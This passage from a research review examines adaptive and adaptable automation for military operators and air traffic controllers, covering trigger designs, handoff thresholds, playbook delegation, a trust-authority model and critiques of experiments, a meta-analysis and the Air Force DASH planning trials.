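Adaptive autonomy removes that work, but the system may misjudge the operator's needs. It might take over a track just as the operator is about to solve it, and the operator then has to find out what changed.

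A planned assistant for air traffic controllers, called CODA, has a mixed arrangement. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its three modes:

- **Manual:** the assistant monitors and informs, and the controller keeps every task.
- **Proactive-Light:** the assistant offers to take a task and waits for approval.
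- **Proactive-Strong:** the assistant starts to take a task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

Proactive-Light resembles level 5 on the ten-point scale and Proactive-Strong resembles level 6, so only Proactive-Strong moves a task when an overloaded controller doesn't respond. That helps more in an emergency, but a controller who doesn't respond may simply not have seen the notice.

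The researchers chose three modes because more would be harder to keep track of, and with only manual and automatic modes the assistant could not offer help. Their paper describes the design and controllers' comments on it, but includes no measurement of whether the assistant improves the controllers' work.

### What sets off a change

A trigger is the condition that makes the system consider a change. Each type has its own characteristic error:

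| Trigger | Example on a radar watch | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Event | More than eight aircraft appear | Helps an expert who is coping, and misses a novice struggling with three odd tracks |
| Operator performance | The operator leaves two tracks unlabelled for 30 seconds | Responds after the work has already suffered, or mistakes careful checking for overload |
| Physiology | Pupils widen and heart rate rises | Mistakes fear, exertion or a change of light for load |
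| Task model | Calculated demand passes a limit | Treats everyone alike, and misses work that the software has no record of |
| Combination | Several of these together | Depends on how many must agree |

An event trigger based on the number of aircraft is easy to explain, since the operator can count them too. Bodily signals may give earlier warning than performance does, if the software that interprets them stays accurate with new people and tasks.

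Combining triggers can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose two triggers each detect 80% of overloaded periods and wrongly respond to 10% of normal ones, and their errors are unrelated. If either trigger can start a change alone, the system detects 96% of overloaded periods but responds to 19% of normal ones. If both are required, false responses fall to 1%, but the system detects only 64% of overloaded periods. In practice the errors would often be related. For example, a frightening but manageable event could both raise the operator's heart rate and slow their responses.

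CODA combines indices for traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Each can be low, medium or high, which the software scores as 1, 2 or 3. For each index, the software combines the score now with the score it predicts for the near future:

index = (weight now × score now) + (weight for the prediction × predicted score)

The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal, traffic that is medium now and likely to be high soon gives an index of 2.5. The software then uses the highest of the three indices, so any one of them can start a change. To limit the damage from bad sensor data, the assistant cannot enter Proactive-Strong unless it has a sufficiently reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

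### From observation to return

In *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, De Greef and Arciszewski (2009) describe both the human and the machine as repeating a loop of collecting data, interpreting the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Adaptive autonomy adds another loop, which changes how the two divide that work. On the radar watch, this added loop would have five steps.

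The system first **observes** the tracks on the screen, the operator's entries and perhaps some bodily signals. It then **estimates** how much help the operator needs. This estimate has to cover the near future, because if help arrives at the peak of an attack, the operator also has to read a notice at the worst moment.

Next it **chooses a task**, which is not always the heaviest one. CODA may take only tasks that are limited in time and consequence, that the controller can see, interrupt and reverse, and that have no direct effect on keeping aircraft apart. A speed change can qualify if it smooths the flow of traffic, but not if its purpose is to prevent a conflict. The radar equivalent would be to give the system distant aircraft on known airline routes and leave every possible attacker with the operator.

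The system then **transfers** the task. Unless it is clear who has the task, the human and the system may both label the track, or neither may. The CODA display moves an aircraft's card from one column to another when responsibility changes. It also shows a short reason and what will happen if the controller does nothing, and lets the controller refuse or reclaim the task.

CODA's designers had to keep those reasons short. Three indices, each with a present and a predicted value at one of three levels, can combine in 3⁶ = 729 ways. The designers therefore also built a decision tree with at most four steps, so that each recommended change follows from a rule a person can read, such as increasing automation when traffic is high or will soon be high.

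Finally, the system **returns** the task. An operator who has been away from the task for ten minutes may not know which aircraft have changed course. Vogl and colleagues recommend ample warning and a clear signal of when and why control is moving. A radar aid could return tracks one at a time, starting with those that need no decision soon, and show what changed while it was handling them.

A planned return of tasks to the operator usually happens when the load has fallen, but if the aid breaks down, the operator may get everything back during the busiest minute of the watch. Simpler support can help if it keeps working. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a study in which highlighting drew attention to aircraft that might come into conflict. Using highlighting alongside more advanced automation could help people when the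 advanced automation failed, but they were worse at detecting the failure if the highlighting failed too. A backup that uses the same faulty radar data as the main aid could therefore make the failure harder to detect.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose a radar aid estimates the operator's load every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. When the load reaches 70, the aid starts labelling distant tracks for the operator, and when it falls below 70, the aid hands that task back. This help lowers the load by 15 points.

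If the operator's load is steady at 74, the aid takes the tracks and the load drops to 59. Because 59 is below the threshold of 70, the aid returns the tracks and the load rises to 74 again. Control goes back and forth even if every estimate is perfect, because the help removes the condition that triggered it.

Separate thresholds prevent this. The aid could take the tracks at 70 but keep them until the load falls to 50. For a return to last, the load afterwards has to stay below the level at which the aid would step in again:

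release threshold + relief from the help < engage threshold

With a release threshold of 50, returning the tracks raises the load to 50 + 15 = 65, which is below 70. A release threshold of 60 would be too high, because the load would rise to 75 and the aid would immediately take the tracks back.

Minimum durations prevent brief peaks in load, such as those caused by a single radio call, from triggering a switch. In the last two columns of the table, the load must stay at 70 or more for 20 seconds before the aid steps in, and at 50 or less for a minute before it hands back control.

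| Seconds | Load without help | One threshold: load | Who has the tracks next | Two thresholds and durations: load | Who has the tracks next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 | Operator | 66 | Operator |
| 10 | 72 | 72 | Aid | 72 | Operator |
| 20 | 66 | 51 | Operator | 66 | Operator |
| 30 | 74 | 74 | Aid | 74 | Operator |
| 40 | 74 | 59 | Operator | 74 | Operator |
| 50 | 74 | 74 | Aid | 74 | Aid |
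| 60 | 74 | 59 | Operator | 59 | Aid |
| 70 | 74 | 74 | Aid | 59 | Aid |
| 80 | 74 | 59 | Operator | 59 | Aid |

A single threshold produces eight transfers in 80 seconds, compared with one for the other design. However, the other design delays help by 20 seconds, during which an operator who receives ten tracks a minute would face three or four more without help. CODA has both safeguards, and Veyrié and colleagues recommend waiting at least as long to withdraw help as to offer it.

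CODA's printed transition rules make an exception when the estimate of the controller's mental state becomes unreliable, returning the assistant from Proactive-Light to Manual. Heavy traffic alone is enough to move it up again, so a faulty sensor on a busy day could restart the switching. Elsewhere the researchers allow the assistant to stay in Proactive-Light when the estimate is unreliable, which seems the better choice, since a broken sensor doesn't reduce the controller's work.

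### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman preferred to let the operator decide when to change the level of automation, and to make the change quicker to request. Their paper, *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, starts from how people delegate to each other. A supervisor can give a colleague a goal and leave the rest open, or specify each step. The paper redefines a level of automation in similar terms, as a pattern of roles and permissions across the parts of a task.

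Their model is a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a complicated move by name because the players have learned it, but they still have some freedom in how they carry it out. Miller, Funk and colleagues had already applied the idea to groups of uncrewed vehicles in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002).

Suppose an operator with three drones calls a play named "watch road". The software breaks it down into flying to the road, searching it, following any vehicle and reporting back. The operator adds three limits:

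- stay north of the river;
- keep enough fuel for the return flight;
- ask before following a vehicle into a town.

The planner then works out the routes and divides the road among the drones. An operator with more time could draw one drone's route by hand and leave the other two to the planner. The level of autonomy would then vary within one mission, because the software could choose two routes itself but would need the operator's approval before a drone entered a town.

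This works only if the operator and the software break the task down in the same way, which is why Miller and Parasuraman require a shared hierarchy of tasks. If the operator thinks "watch" includes following vehicles but the software's definition does not, the drones will not follow a vehicle that drives away. The software also needs a way to report that no plan fits the limits. Otherwise the operator may wait for drones that can't reach the road without crossing the river.

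Calling a play still takes time, so the operator would do best to call it before the workload rises. A standing instruction given at the start of a watch could help, such as telling the aid to take distant airliners whenever more than eight tracks appear. The system would later start the change itself, but under a rule the operator chose. Adaptive and adaptable autonomy can overlap in this way, and Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* treats delegation as a basis for both.

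Miller and Parasuraman conclude that delegation can improve performance while keeping the operator's load manageable. They support this with an argument, a prototype for planning drone missions and an example of its use. A prototype can show that software can interpret plays, but they would need an experiment to measure the operator's load.

### Dividing the work track by track

*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) addresses the risks of overload and underload as smaller crews handle more information.

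An object-based scheme divides work by object as well as by task. On a ship, the objects are mostly tracks, and each track needs several jobs, such as classifying it, assessing its threat and choosing a response. With 20 tracks and three jobs for each, the operator and the machine have 60 pieces of work to divide. An ordinary adaptive system might hand all classification to the machine, while an object-based one can hand over the classification of 12 routine airliners and leave the other eight tracks with the operator.

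Here is one possible division during a busy period, with invented tracks:

| Tracks | Classify | Assess threat | Choose response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 airliners on their normal routes | Machine | Machine, with a notice to the operator | Operator |
| Track 12, the diverting airliner | Operator, with advice | Operator, with advice | Operator |
| Fast aircraft approaching from the sea | Operator, with advice | Operator, with advice | Operator |
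| Six fishing boats | Machine | Machine | Operator |

Moving a few tracks at a time keeps each change in the operator's load small. If each airliner adds two points to the load, the machine can take only as many as it needs to, and returning one raises the load by only two points. The machine can also keep its own assessment of the tracks that the operator handles, since both run through the same loop. It could then warn of a disagreement, or take over a track without assessing it from scratch.

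The operator has to remember, or be able to see, who has which track. Dividing the tracks can also hide a pattern, because four aircraft that look harmless separately may form an attack together, and an operator who has only two of them might not notice. A sensible rule would be to keep aircraft that might be acting together under one owner.

Other naval designers have varied the level of autonomy by function. *Designing by Degree* compares three ways of working with an uncrewed surface vessel: delegating tasks at a single level, delegating goals at a single level, and varying the level across the stages of a decision. Experts thought the third best fitted operations, regulations and the available technology. Their opinion is a reasonable basis for choosing what to build, but it does not show how crews would perform with it.

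*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an evaluation of an adaptive system in a realistic command setting and notes that most earlier research was done in the laboratory. Vogl and colleagues found a similar shortage in aviation. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers from 2,555 search results, which left 133 articles, and only 13 of those applied adaptive automation.

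### A model in which authority follows trust

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, October 2025) proposes a mathematical model of a person and an AI system that learn from each other while planning an operation. The model tracks six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared situation awareness, the person's trust in the AI, the AI's authority and the person's cognitive load. The person and the AI can each improve the other's knowledge through feedback. High cognitive load slows the person's learning, and a volatile environment reduces the AI's competence.

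The AI's authority rises with trust and shared awareness and falls with uncertainty. With the weights from their example, the rule is:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The example is an imaginary strike on an air-defence network in a coastal city. A cyberattack would disable the network's command servers for 60 minutes so that aircraft could enter, but it might also cut hospital data links and disrupt control of shipping. A planner and an AI have an hour to assess proportionality, which means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage.

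At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25, uncertainty 0.35 and the AI's authority 0.20. The first change in authority is therefore a rise of 0.18 (0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875). Maathuis and Cools write that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but this equation does not ensure it. If uncertainty jumped to 1 with trust and awareness unchanged, authority would still rise slightly, by 0.0175. With uncertainty at 0.35, and trust and awareness equal, both would have to be below about 0.11 for authority to fall.

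The paper also describes a safety rule that lowers authority when the person's load passes a limit. The printed equation for authority has no term for this rule, although the simulation may include one.

The equation for load raises a further doubt:

change in load = a × rate of incoming tasks − b × (1 − authority)

Here, a and b are positive weights, and 1 − authority is the share of work that the person still does by hand. As printed, the equation reduces the load when the person does more by hand, so handing work to the AI would increase the load, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The trust equation has a similar problem. It subtracts a term that appears to stand for the quality of the AI's explanations, so better explanations would reduce trust. These may be printing errors, but a reader would need the code to tell which version of the equations produced the results.

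In the simulation, learning and trust improve for the first half-hour and the AI gains authority cautiously. Trust then collapses, the AI's authority falls too, and the balance between military advantage and civilian harm turns negative. The score for this balance is positive for 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools treat this as a failure to meet the legal standard, which means the planners would have to delay, change or abandon the strike.

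The score falls partly because the model makes military advantage depend on how much authority the AI has. In a real assessment, the advantage of disabling an air-defence network would depend mainly on what the network protects and what the aircraft would do next. Taking a task back from the AI might make the planners slower or less certain, but it would not make the target less important. The share of the hour with a positive score is also an odd test, because a commander has to judge the attack on the information available when deciding.

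Maathuis and Cools conclude that their model is effective, partly because it withdraws authority under uncertainty, as doctrine would expect. However, they built that behaviour into the model, and no planners took part. The simulation can show what its assumptions imply, for example that trust may collapse faster than the safeguards can respond, but not whether real planners' trust behaves that way. Researchers could begin to test this by giving planning staff the same scenario, measuring their trust and cognitive load every few minutes, and comparing the results with the simulated curves.

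## What have tests of adaptive autonomy found?

Researchers have tested adaptive systems on people since the early 1990s, nearly always in simulators. People often do better with an adaptive system than with no automation, but that does not show that the adapting helped. A radar aid that switched on at random for half the watch might also improve performance, because it would label some of the tracks.

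What an experiment can show depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | If people do better with the adaptive system, the reason could be |
|---|---|
| No automation | Good timing, or simply having some help |
| The same automation, always on | Good timing, or simply having less automation |
| The same amount of automation at unrelated times | Good timing |

### Help at the right moment

*Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, describes a test in which participants operated simulated uncrewed aircraft while sensors recorded their bodily signals. A neural network used these signals to classify their load as high or low in real time, and the system helped them when it was high. They performed significantly better than they did without help, and also better than when help came at random times. The gain was larger when the researchers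 set the difficult version of the task for each person than when they used a group average.

Researchers working with NASA used an even stricter control. Thirty-six people used a joystick to keep a marker on target while listening for tones. For one group, the system switched the joystick task between manual and automatic according to each person's brain activity. A second, "yoked" group received the same sequence of switches as the first, regardless of their own brain activity, and a third received a random sequence. People performed better and reported a lower load when the switches followed their own brain activity.

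These two experiments are the best evidence here that timing matters in itself. They are weaker evidence about working military systems, because software that estimates cognitive load from bodily signals tends to become less accurate with new people and new tasks.

### Supervising robots

In the 2000s the US Army expected its operators to supervise several uncrewed air and ground vehicles and occasionally take manual control, according to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. Raja Parasuraman's group at George Mason University tested adaptive help for this kind of work in 2009. Participants identified targets from an aircraft, planned a ground robot's route, answered messages and watched a map for changes. They did this with no automation, with software that always helped them recognise targets, or with an adaptive version. The adaptive version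 tracked how many map changes the participant noticed and switched on the software only when that number fell below a threshold.

Both constant and adaptive automation improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced load. Adaptive automation did significantly better than constant automation on change detection and load. More automation cannot explain this advantage, because people in the constant condition had it all the time. But the experiment had no group that received automation at random times, so it cannot rule out a benefit from having less automation or from the switching itself, since a change on the screen might make people more alert whenever it happens.

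A later experiment, presented in Dayton, Ohio, in 2013, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Participants supervised several simulated drones, and the level of autonomy changed with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. This doesn't prove that timing is irrelevant, because the experiment was small and could have missed a difference, and the first group also had more changes of level. But an adaptive system should have to perform better than one that changes levels on a simple timer.

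De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) used the mission with air and ground robots again, but with target software that made mistakes. In their second experiment, the adaptive version gave help depending on how busy the task was. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, reports that participants had a significantly lower load with adaptive help than with constant help or none, and by the end trusted the robots more than people with constant help did. Johnson thinks this was probably because the help came only at busy moments. The advantage over constant help was in participants' own ratings of their load, trust and confidence, which are weaker evidence than finding more targets would be.

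### Half an aid

A team largely from the University of Central Florida published a more detailed test in 2013. Sixty students each drove a simulated robot along a set route through a town. They also had to click on armed enemies in the robot's video and report when icons appeared, disappeared or moved on a second map. The map task alternated between easy and hard.

The experiment tested whether help works better when it relieves the mental resource under most strain, as multiple resource theory suggests. The task mainly taxed the students' eyes. Thirty-one students had an aid that made a sound whenever the map changed, which relieved their eyes. The other 29 had an aid that drove the robot, which mostly relieved their hands. Each student did four 24-minute runs, two with the aid always on and two with an adaptive version.

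| Average result | Sound, always on | Sound, adaptive | Driving, always on | Driving, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes identified | 59.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Enemies detected | 71.6% | 77.2% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Load on NASA-TLX | 69.4 | 69.3 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| Heart-rate variability, change from rest | −2.1 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 11.2 |

With both aids, the adaptive version led students to detect more enemies but fewer map changes. Judging by heart-rate variability, which is usually higher when load is lower, adapting reduced the load for students with the sound and increased it for those with the driving aid. The researchers take this as support for their theory that an adaptive aid has to relieve the right resource, but the students' own ratings of overall load did not show this pattern.

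A bigger problem is that the adaptive version always responded to changes in demand three minutes late. The researchers built in this delay to imitate the time a system might need to detect a change in load and confirm that it would last. But each full period of high or low demand lasted only six minutes. Over a 24-minute run, the aid was on for 6 of the 12 busy minutes and 6 of the 12 quiet ones, so it matched demand no better than chance.

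The map results for the adaptive version look like those of an aid that was simply on half the time. Students identified 59.7% of changes with the sound always on and 43.6% in the stretches when it was off. The midpoint is 51.6%, close to the 50.3% they identified with the adaptive version. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about well-timed help. It does show that the type of aid matters, because students with the sound identified 55% of map changes on average, against 42% for those with the driving aid.

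In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) compared types of help by applying adaptive automation to one of four functions in a simulated air traffic task. They recruited 47 students, seven of them for a pilot study. People adapted better when the automation covered acquiring information or taking action than when it covered analysis or decisions. Driving is a form of action, but it was not what overloaded people in the Florida experiment, so a designer would do better to find out what is overloading the operators than to rely on a general ranking of functions.

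Kaber and colleagues also describe a 1997 study by Hilburn and colleagues that, unusually for this research, tested experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers used a tool that planned aircraft descents and warned of conflicts. Their mental load rose less when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off.

### When the operator starts the change

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested delegation by the operator with RoboFlag, a game in which each person directed up to eight simulated robots to capture an opponent's flag. Players could steer robots from point to point, call automated "plays", or do both. They supervised the robots effectively, as measured by how many missions they completed and how long the missions took, and did better when they could choose between the two methods than when they had only one. This supports playbooks,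 but no version of the game let the software start a change in automation, so the study does not show whether the operator or the software should start it.

In a simulation of several uncrewed vehicles, Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared letting participants set the level of automation with having the system change it according to how well they were doing. Setting the level themselves increased participants' load, but they noticed more changes and felt more confident in their decisions.

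Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Their participants monitored an automated system, managed resources and did a tracking task that could be manual or automatic. In one experiment, brain signals switched the tracking task between the two modes, and in the other, the participants switched it themselves. Participants using the brain-based system had a lower load and knew the gauge readings better, though other differences between the two experiments could have contributed.

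Both studies found that choosing the level of automation added to the load, but their findings differ on what people gained from it. Stress may partly explain the difference. Johnson reports that in experiments by Sauer and colleagues, no mode was clearly better for the main task in calm conditions. Under high stress, people who controlled the automation used more active strategies and felt more confident. When the system stepped in because of poor performance, people sometimes reported more load, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because they took the help as a reprimand.

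### Imposed and approved handoffs

The system can also propose a change and ask the operator to approve it. Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared handoffs that the operator approved with ones that the system imposed. Their participants were 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. Few other experiments on adaptive autonomy have tested military professionals.

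The aviators did the simulated cockpit task described earlier, handling warning lights, radio calls, tracking and fuel while their load was estimated by the IMPRINT model instead of sensors. When the load rose above an upper limit, the system picked the job that would reduce it most if automated. When the load fell below a lower limit, the system picked a job to give back to the aviator. The automation scored about 80% on most jobs, roughly what a novice would manage, so the aviators had good reason not to hand over everything.

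Two kinds of handoff and two displays gave four versions, and each aviator used every version for ten minutes:

- **Approved handoff:** a switch turned red to suggest automating a job or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided.
- **Imposed handoff:** the system made the change, and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it.
- **Transparent display:** an extra panel showed the estimated load and the limits that triggered a change, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's decision rules.
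- **Opaque display:** the panel disappeared, but the switches remained.

The researchers measured load, situation awareness and trust in several ways each, and combined the measures for each of the three. They report the size of each effect as η², which here is:

η² = F / (F + 23)

F is larger when a difference between versions is consistent from one aviator to the next, and 23 is one less than the number of aviators. For the effect of handoffs on situation awareness, F was 31.75, so η² was 31.75 / 54.75 = 0.58. This means that the kind of handoff accounted for 58% of the variation that remained after the researchers allowed for the other effects and for steady differences between aviators. The p-values in brackets give the probability of a result at least this large if the design made no difference:

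| Combined measure | Effect of display | Effect of handoff | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 0.35 (p = 0.002) | 0.07 (p = 0.205) | 0.29 (p = 0.006) |
| Situation awareness | 0.29 (p = 0.005) | 0.58 (p < 0.001) | 0.24 (p = 0.012) |
| Trust | 0.11 (p = 0.098) | 0.34 (p = 0.002) | 0.10 (p = 0.131) |

An interaction means that the display's effect depended on the kind of handoff. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased load, chiefly when aviators also had to approve handoffs. They consider the opaque display with approved handoffs the best combination overall and the transparent display with imposed handoffs the worst. They recommend that Army aviation use opaque displays and approved handoffs by default, and offer transparency in training, in quieter phases or on request.

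### Do the results support the advice?

The averages for individual measures are less consistent. For the load measures, Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant a higher load. The table below reverses them back, so higher is better in every row except NASA-TLX and the last row, which measures how much aviators kept watching a job after the system took it over.

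| Average | Opaque, imposed | Opaque, approved | Transparent, imposed | Transparent, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Load on NASA-TLX | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Perceiving the current state (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehending it (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
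| Projecting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time on the fuel job while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Aviators' ratings of their load hardly differed between the transparent and opaque displays. The only individual load measures with a statistically significant difference were multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score. According to the text, both were worse with the transparent display, but according to the printed averages both were better. The text and the averages also conflict on projection, which is described as better with the opaque display although the average was more than twice as high with the transparent one.

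The averages and the text can't both be right. The printed signs may be wrong, or the researchers may have made an error in combining the measures. They used principal component analysis, which replaces related measures with a smaller number of combined scores. The direction of such a score is arbitrary, so a high value need not mean high load. Until someone resolves this with the original data, the finding that transparency increased load is too doubtful to guide cockpit design.

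Even if the finding is correct, it concerns only one panel. The panel took up space, needed attention and came with extra controls, any of which might add to load regardless of what it displayed. It also showed the aviator's own estimated load, whereas an explanation such as "Left airliners' route" describes the outside world and can help an operator check a label. A better test would put a short reason next to the switch, with no extra panel.

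"Opaque" is also a slightly misleading name for the other display, because its switches still showed aviators what the system suggested changing. It hid the load estimate and the limits behind the suggestion. The advice to use opaque displays therefore doesn't mean that operators can do without knowing which tasks the machine has.

The evidence for approved handoffs is stronger. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when aviators approved the handoffs and 0.64 when the system imposed them. The difference was 0.25 with the transparent display and 0.15 with the opaque one. Radio scores averaged 69 with approved handoffs and 44 with imposed ones, the clearest effect of handoff type on any performance score (η² = 0.65).

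Part of the gain in comprehension may have come from the questions used to measure it. The researchers froze the simulation and asked, for example, which jobs had been automatic during the previous round. Someone who had pressed the switches would remember that better. The result is still useful, because confusion over who has a task is one of the main dangers of a handoff, but it does not show that aviators understood the rest of the situation better. They were slightly worse at perceiving the current state when they approved the handoffs.

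The evidence on trust mostly concerns where aviators looked. When they had approved handoffs, they spent less time watching the fuel job while it was automatic. This was the only individual trust measure to show a significant effect. Their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as better-calibrated trust. But the aviators could choose what to hand over and may have kept the jobs they wanted to watch. With automation that scores only about 80%, watching less could also mean relying on it too much.

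Vogl and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The sample of 24 people was small and included few mid-career aviators, and trust may take much longer than a ten-minute session to develop. They tested only two extremes of each feature. The task ran on a desktop computer, without the motion, stress or stakes of a real flight. Every version included adaptive automation, so the experiment can compare adaptive designs but can't show whether adaptive automation itself helps.

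### When nobody answers

An overloaded operator may not respond to a handoff that needs approval, a weakness this approach shares with CODA's Proactive-Light mode. In this experiment, the system suggested a handoff by changing the colour of a small switch in the corner of a crowded screen. An aviator dealing with a radio call and low fuel could easily miss it.

The modelled load is weak evidence that this happened, or at least that some aviators turned help down. It was slightly higher on average with approved handoffs (25.3 against 22.7), though not significantly so. It also varied much more between aviators with approved handoffs, where the standard deviation was above 8 with both displays. With imposed handoffs, the standard deviation was 1.2 with one display and 1.6 with the other, so nearly everyone had a similar load. Some aviators probably accepted plenty of help and others very little.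 Those who refused may have been coping well, which a task model cannot detect.

Vogl and colleagues would allow imposed handoffs in emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear justification and a quick way for the aviator to take back control. Barnes and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which the operator agrees before the mission when the machine's decisions will take precedence. For example, a pilot might agree before takeoff that the system may take over the radio if two suggestions in a row go unanswered.

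Nobody in the Army experiment had an arrangement like that, or even a chance to veto a change. Some of the imposed version's poor results may therefore come from aviators being unable to take a job back, rather than from the system initiating the change. A follow-up could test this by adding a version in which the system acts after five seconds unless the aviator objects, and the aviator can reclaim the job at any time.

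### Adding the experiments together

Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in a meta-analysis of adaptive automation. It started from 280 search results, of which about 50 looked relevant enough to read in full. The results use Hedges' g, the same scale as the meta-analyses of human-AI teams, with positive values meaning that people did better with adaptive automation:

| Outcome | g | 95% confidence interval |
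|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Load (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, but the text gives no figures |

On NASA-TLX, where the Army aviators' scores had a standard deviation of nearly 10, a g of 0.50 would be a reduction of about five points. That would be worthwhile if real, but the paper makes this hard to check. It never lists the 35 studies. Many of its 22 references are theory or reviews, and two of the three studies it names as showing lower load (Park and colleagues, 2018, and Wang and colleagues, 2020) are missing from the list. The methods include calculating how much the results varied between studies, but the results section does not give these statistics. All three intervals also extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which is surprising for three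 different outcomes.

Johnson also pools studies that compared adaptive automation with constant automation and studies that compared it with no automation. If most of the gain came from the second group, it might show only that automation helps. The analysis counts changes as adaptive whether the system or the operator starts them, so the averages cannot show which of the two should.

Johnson writes that load ratings were lower with adaptive automation in nearly all the studies that measured load. The two George Mason experiments found this too, but the Florida one did not. The meta-analysis also finds that gains are smallest and least consistent when poor performance triggers the change, yet the 2009 George Mason system used this kind of trigger and did better than constant automation. Both findings can be true, because one system can do well even when the average gain is small. But the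 2009 result is a reason not to rule out performance triggers based on a ranking reported without numbers.

Johnson and the Army researchers agree that people should be able to override the system, but Johnson considers transparency essential, while the Army researchers would mostly switch it off. Neither has strong evidence for their position on transparency. Johnson does not report how much larger the effects were in transparent systems, and the Army researchers' averages conflict with their conclusion. A short line saying which job has moved between the person and the system, and why, would partly satisfy both.

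The meta-analysis has almost no evidence on whether handing tasks back keeps operators in practice, which was one of the hopes for adaptive autonomy. None of the 35 studies measured skills over the long term, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no significant difference between people who had used adaptive and constant automation. The other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, because the machine had handled the critical parts.

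## How can a trial show that a decision aid helps its operators?

Most of the experiments on explanations tested students or members of the public, but the US Air Force has tested AI planning software with working battle managers, the officers and enlisted specialists who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. It held three trials, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in 2025. In each trial, several companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for one step of planning, while operators tried it and told the developers what to change.

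The best-known result comes from the third trial, in which 97% of the best software's plans were workable, compared with 48% of people's plans. This shows that software can plan well when someone has prepared the data for it. It is weaker evidence that the software improves an operator's decisions, because the comparison did not include people using the software.

### Three trials in 2025

| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
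|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Match a weapon system to a target | Draw up whole courses of action |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Claimed speed | Decisions 7 times faster | Recommendations 16 times faster | Up to 90% faster |
| Claimed quantity | 3 times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
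| Claimed quality | Errors on par with people's | Errors on par with people's | 97% workable for the best software, 48% for people |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that operators in the first trial worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then similar scenarios with the new software. Because the software came second, its measured benefit includes any improvement from practice on the first scenario. Practice alone is unlikely to make decisions seven times faster, but it could account for a smaller gain.

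Reports of the second trial give different speed gains because they measure different things. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people needed about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) expresses this as 400 times as many plans per second. The wait for a set of plans was 120 times shorter with the software. None of these figures measures how long an operator took to choose a plan. An airman told DefenseScoop that the whole process took about ten minutes without the software and was much quicker with it.

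More plans can also give an operator more to check. Two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes per problem. The programs ranked their solutions, so the operator would look at the first few, and a trial should score those.

Claude said that some of the plans would not have worked. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software proposed without allowing for cloud. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force projects that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

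### Software against people

According to the official release on the third trial, published by the US military's news service DVIDS, people typically took around 19 minutes and the software took less than one. Some press accounts garble the results. For example, the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt swaps two figures when it reports that the AI was 97% faster and that 90% of its proposals were acceptable.

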